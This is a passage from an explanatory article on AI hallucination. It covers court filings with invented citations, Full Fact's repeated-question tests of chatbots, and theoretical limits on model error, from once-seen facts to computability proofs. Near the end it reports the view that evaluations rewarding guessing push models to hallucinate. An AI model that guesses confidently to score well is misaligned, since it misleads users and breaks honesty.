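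Some of the decline is probably due to cases being added to the list late. The list grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of the cases in Robert's figures date from that period, so Charlotin must also have added well over 100 older ones. The counts for the latest quarters are likely to rise in the same way. But the fourth quarter would need a great many late additions to reach the level of the first, so a real fall is more likely.

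In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate count of confirmed and suspected cases, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which reached 100 in October 2026. A few days later the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. According to the passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer in an internet search. Someone can therefore pick up an invented case from a search engine without using a chatbot.

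### How fewer errors can produce more cases

Between 2023 and early 2026, models improved while court cases multiplied. Four quantities determine how many cases reach a list like Charlotin's, and the quality of the model directly affects only the second. The numbers here are imaginary:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of drafts with an invented citation | 40% | 10% |
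| Share of those filed without correction | 25% | 25% |
| Share of those that a court notices and the list records | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 1,000 |

The drafts are four times less likely to contain an invented citation, and the list grows ten times as fast.

Some evidence suggests that the first row has grown. Hicks cites a survey of law students with summer jobs at law firms, in which 96% said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. People without a lawyer have also taken up these tools. The second row depends on the models people use, which include free versions and the ones behind search engines. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP report, found that the offending documents came mostly from chatbots. A court may also rule on a filing months after someone drafted it, by which time the model may have been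 replaced.

Detection has improved too. Judges and opposing lawyers know what to look for, and Charlotin now finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automatic extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get, so his list doesn't reliably show which countries have the largest problem.

The same four quantities allow more than one explanation for the fall during 2026. Better models would lower the second row, as Charlotin believes. Fines and publicity would lower the third by making people check their citations, and free checking tools like those Hicks describes would help. Nobody counts the filings drafted with AI, so the list can't be used to calculate any model's error rate or to separate these causes. For the same reason, Queen and Zou's near-zero rates can't be used to predict how many invented cases courts will see next year.

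### Asking the same question every day

Anyone can look up an invented case long after a chatbot produced it, but most chatbot answers leave no public record. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started to collect some systematically. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, then marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and doubts, timeliness, consistency and fairness on civic matters. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

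The answers to many of the questions were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. Some answers presented old information as current or did not reflect a change in a policy or figure. Several models gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Answers were clearly inconsistent from one day to another in only a handful of cases, including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

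An answer can change overnight because the model draws its tokens partly at random, but a search may also return different pages, or the company may have updated the product. Full Fact sees only the answers, so it cannot easily tell which of these caused a change. Repeating the test is still worthwhile. If a chatbot answers each question correctly nine times out of ten, a 22-question test on a single day could easily find anything from no errors to five, and two such tests a day apart might rank the same chatbots differently.

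Fact-checkers chose the questions for their importance to British voters and claimants rather than as a typical sample of what people ask, so the results do not give an error rate for chatbots in general use. Asking a question again the next day can reveal an answer that changes. Like semantic entropy, however, this check misses errors that recur every time, such as presenting England's rule for a benefit as the rule for the whole country.

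## Why some hallucination persists

The best models now rarely invent a citation, but no method has eliminated hallucination, and theorists disagree about whether any could. Some have proved lower limits on how often a model errs, given certain assumptions about its training. Others have used the theory of computation to prove that every model must fail on some questions. A model that fails on some questions can still make errors very rarely, though journalists have taken such proofs to mean that hallucination will never stop.

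### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots. The task it sets them is easier than the real one because all the training text is true, each document contains at most one fact, the world does not change and no prompts mislead the model. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule connects them. One such fact is that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model cannot work this out without having read it, whereas it can work out that 572 is less than 120,523.

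The result applies to models that are calibrated, meaning that if a model generates each of a group of statements with a probability of one in a million, those statements have an average frequency of one in a million in real text. Suppose that 20% of the facts in new text would be missing from the training data. A calibrated model must then give about 20% of its probability, or more, to statements that are not in that data. It cannot identify the true ones, and false ones are far more common, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

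Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Good–Turing estimation estimates their share as the fraction of mentions in the training data whose fact appears only once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If we remove one mention from the training data at random, this fraction is the chance that the remaining data does not contain its fact. A new mention from the same source has almost the same chance of containing a fact that is missing from the full training data.

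For example, suppose the training data mention birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The once-seen share is 20%, so about 20% of the birthdays in new text will belong to people whose birthday is missing from the training data. If a calibrated model spreads this 20% evenly over the 365 possible dates for each person, 364 of every 365 of these guesses are wrong, and the overall error rate is 19.9%. The model may have memorised the 20 million birthdays it read once, so the errors need not involve those people. Their number only shows how many other people the training data probably left out.

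The exact result includes some corrections. With a probability of at least 1 − c,

error rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 3r/c − √(6 ln(6/c) / n)

where r is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones and n is the number of training documents. The last term is negligible for a large training set, but the one before it can be large. For birthdays, r is 1/364. If c is 0.1, this term is 8.2 points and the lower limit for a calibrated model is about 12%. If c is 0.01, the term is 82 points and the formula gives no useful limit. Birthdays also violate the assumption that all unread statements are equally likely to be true, because one known birthday rules out 364 other dates.

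Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that suits birthdays better and allows for prompts and "I don't know". With N training examples and a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the lower limit on the error rate is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%. The paper also describes a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the limit can't be much higher than 18%.

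The share of facts that appear only once in the training text varies with the type of fact. In a hypothetical example from Kalai and Vempala, if half of all posts about lunches appeared only once, a calibrated model would get about half of its statements about lunches wrong. Authors and libraries list books and articles in many places, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for models to invent references, even though more than half of ChatGPT's citations were fake at the time. The best models have since nearly stopped inventing references, which fits their view. More training text may not solve the problem for obscure facts, because in many collections the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows.

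Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the once-seen share, from about zero. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate, as the formula allows.

### The classification bound

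In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues also cover errors unrelated to rare facts. They start from the idea that a model that generates only valid statements must, in effect, be able to tell valid statements from errors. They therefore turn the model into a classifier and measure how often it is wrong.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors drawn at random from E. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The bound is

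err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. The letters stand for "Is it valid?"
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all accepted statements and the share of real text that these statements make up.

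Suppose the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 20% of real text. If δ is zero, the model also gives 20% of its probability to the rejected statements. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones add up to at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 20% must be errors. The bound has a factor of 2 because valid statements are only half of the test, so 20% of real text is 10% of the test items. Errors that the classifier wrongly accepts also raise the bound, because the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|.

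A small example shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. Take 100 people whose birthdays appear equally often in real text. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors, so |V|/|E| is 0.3%. The model gives the correct birthdays of 80 people a probability of 1% each, which matches real text. It spreads the remaining 20% over all 7,300 possible dates for the other 20 people, so each date gets 1/36,500. This is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the classifier rejects all of these dates, including the 20 correct ones. Those 20 mistakes make up 10% of the test, and the bound is 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0 = 19.7%. The actual error rate is 19.9%.

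The table compares this model with two others that know the same 80 birthdays.

| Response for the other 20 people | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability over all dates | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Always gives the same wrong date for each person | 20% | None | 20% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | None | 0% |

To avoid the errors, a model has to give up calibration in this sense, but doing so does not guarantee fewer errors. A model that always gives the same wrong dates is as miscalibrated as one that abstains.

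Base models tend to have a small δ because training tends to correct the mismatch. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor would lower the training loss. Later training can undo this correction. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

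A better model can lower the classification bound, because err_iiv depends partly on the model's abilities. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word and reliably counts one. But reasoning cannot supply an arbitrary fact that is missing from the training data. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

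### Going beyond the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used Kalai and Vempala's framework to examine whether a model could avoid errors by not being calibrated. They use "innovation" for the total probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training data. If at most K statements are true, and U statements are absent from the training data and equally likely to be true, each of those U statements has at most a K/U chance of being true. If K is 1,000 and U is one million, that chance is at most one in a thousand. A model that assigns 10% of its probability to these statements then has an expected error rate of at least 9.99%, whether or not it is calibrated.

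This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and a larger training set helps only if it reduces innovation. In this framework, a model can avoid error entirely only if it never produces a statement that was absent from the training data. It can still say "I don't know" if the training data contain such replies.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all statements the model has not read are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new numbers. Das and Srivastava also trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely followed the share that judges did not accept as reviews. But the judges assessed only whether a text could be a review, not whether its content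 was true, and the result may not carry over to modern models.

Other theorists study cases in which there are patterns to learn. A program receives examples from an unknown "language", meaning any set of strings, and has to produce new members of it. Suppose the language could be the multiples of 2, of 4 or of 8, and the program has received 4, 8 and 12. These examples rule out the multiples of 8. Either of the other two languages could be the right one, but 16 belongs to both, so the program can safely produce it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one, a program can eventually stop making errors without anyone pointing out its mistakes.

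*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends this to collections of languages too large to put in a list. For some of these collections, a program can succeed only if it is allowed to keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For others, allowing any error rate below 100% is not enough. Avoiding errors can also narrow the output. In the example, a program that produces only multiples of 4 is always right, but if the language is the multiples of 2, it never produces 6 or 10. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that for many classes of languages, a model that generalises must either produce some invalid strings or miss some valid ones.

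### The computability argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, drop the assumptions about calibration and rare facts. They count any computer program that always produces an answer as a language model, and assume that every question has exactly one correct answer. Any other answer counts as a hallucination, including a wrong sum or an incomplete list, so their definition is wider than the usual one.

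Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Write all the models in a list, with a separate entry for each model at each stage of training, and write all possible questions in another list. Then define the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

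| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model in the list is wrong at least once. If the questions allow more than two answers, the truth for question 3 can differ from the answers of all three of the first models, and the truth for question 4 can differ from those of the first four. Model 3 is then wrong on question 3 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors. More data or a different network does not help, because the resulting model is already in the list. To cover every possible program, Xu and colleagues apply the same argument to each model separately, with a different f for each.

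The proof's weakness is that it constructs the truth from the models' answers. It shows only that for any model there is some possible set of correct answers that the model fails to learn, not that the model fails on the facts of this world. The constructed f is computable, so another program could answer the same questions correctly. Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate because their formal world is part of the real one. That conclusion is fair for a model that has to learn every computable function, but it does not follow for one that answers questions about vaccines or football.

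A related argument does produce a real question that a system cannot answer correctly. Suppose a system always replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and always gives the same reply to the same question. A program asks the system, "Will this program print 'yes'?" It then prints "no" if the reply is "yes", and "yes" if the reply is anything else, so "yes" and "no" are both wrong. "I don't know" is not an error, but the program then prints "yes", so the system has failed to give an answer that exists.

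When a model can't answer every question correctly, it can abstain to avoid giving false answers, but it must then leave some questions unanswered. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines this trade-off between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing an answer to a large set of questions.

Xu and colleagues also list ordinary tasks that take current models too long. One is listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. There are 1,048,576 such strings at length 20, and each extra letter doubles the number. Other examples, such as finding a subset of numbers that adds up to a given total, are beyond all such models only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. A model that fails at these tasks does not have to invent anything, because it can stop or respond that the task is too long.

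### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The proof by Xu and colleagues counts the questions a model gets wrong but does not account for how often people ask them. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof and show that it is compatible with an arbitrarily low error rate.

Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. A model that is wrong on every question after the tenth would get infinitely many questions wrong. But those make up only 1 in 1,024 of the questions people ask, so the error rate is about 0.1%. If the model also learns the next ten answers, the rate falls to about one in a million, though it would still get infinitely many questions wrong.

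Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any set of correct answers and any fixed distribution of questions, enough training data can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as desired. They assume that every training answer is acceptable and that the training questions are drawn at random from the questions users ask.

The method in their proof is a program that memorises the training answers, repeats them when the same questions come up, and returns an empty text for any other question. With enough data, the training set includes nearly every question people are likely to ask.

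For questions of up to 20 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples, far more than is practical. They show that no method can do much better without further assumptions about language. Real models need far less data because language has patterns, which let a model answer a question it has never seen in exactly that form.

Their result counters the claim that computability makes frequent errors unavoidable, and they attribute frequent hallucination to the data or the algorithm. But the result does not show that a practical training set would be enough to make errors rare. For arbitrary facts, the share that appear exactly once in the training data is more informative, because researchers can estimate it for a particular training set.

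### What abstaining and looking things up can change

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions, using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they expect that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but note that a model can decline those questions.

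This is compatible with the computability argument. The database program answers only questions its developers have prepared, whereas Xu and colleagues consider a model that people use to solve all kinds of problems. They agree that a model that never answers cannot hallucinate. But once it answers a question outside its training data, some possible truth would make the answer wrong.

In practice, a chatbot falls between these extremes, and its error rate depends on how well it detects the questions it would get wrong. In the example of the 100 birthdays, a model that declines to answer for 90% of the people whose birthdays it would get wrong gives about two wrong dates instead of 20. The theorems do not rule out an error rate of 0.2% or 0.02%, but even at 0.01%, a service that gives 100 million answers a day would give 10,000 false ones.

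Looking up the answer can keep a model from either getting it wrong or leaving it out. Kalai and Vempala see a reason to consult a database even if it contains only facts from the training data, because the model may not have stored them reliably. Xu and colleagues note that their main theorem does not cover a model with such outside help. But search may not help a model count the letters in a word.

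Chatbots are also trained further after the base-model stage, so the once-seen share does not set a minimum for their errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper that *Nature* published in May 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to tests that reward guessing. Developers can change those tests, but they cannot make arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, deducible from other facts.

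The argument that hallucination is inevitable is weakest when a model writes from a source document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for hallucination there, because a program can check each summary against its source and discard those that fail. If an article refers only to "Mr Smith", for example, the program can reject any summary that adds a first name. In practice, the checker makes mistakes, which limit how much hallucination this method can remove.
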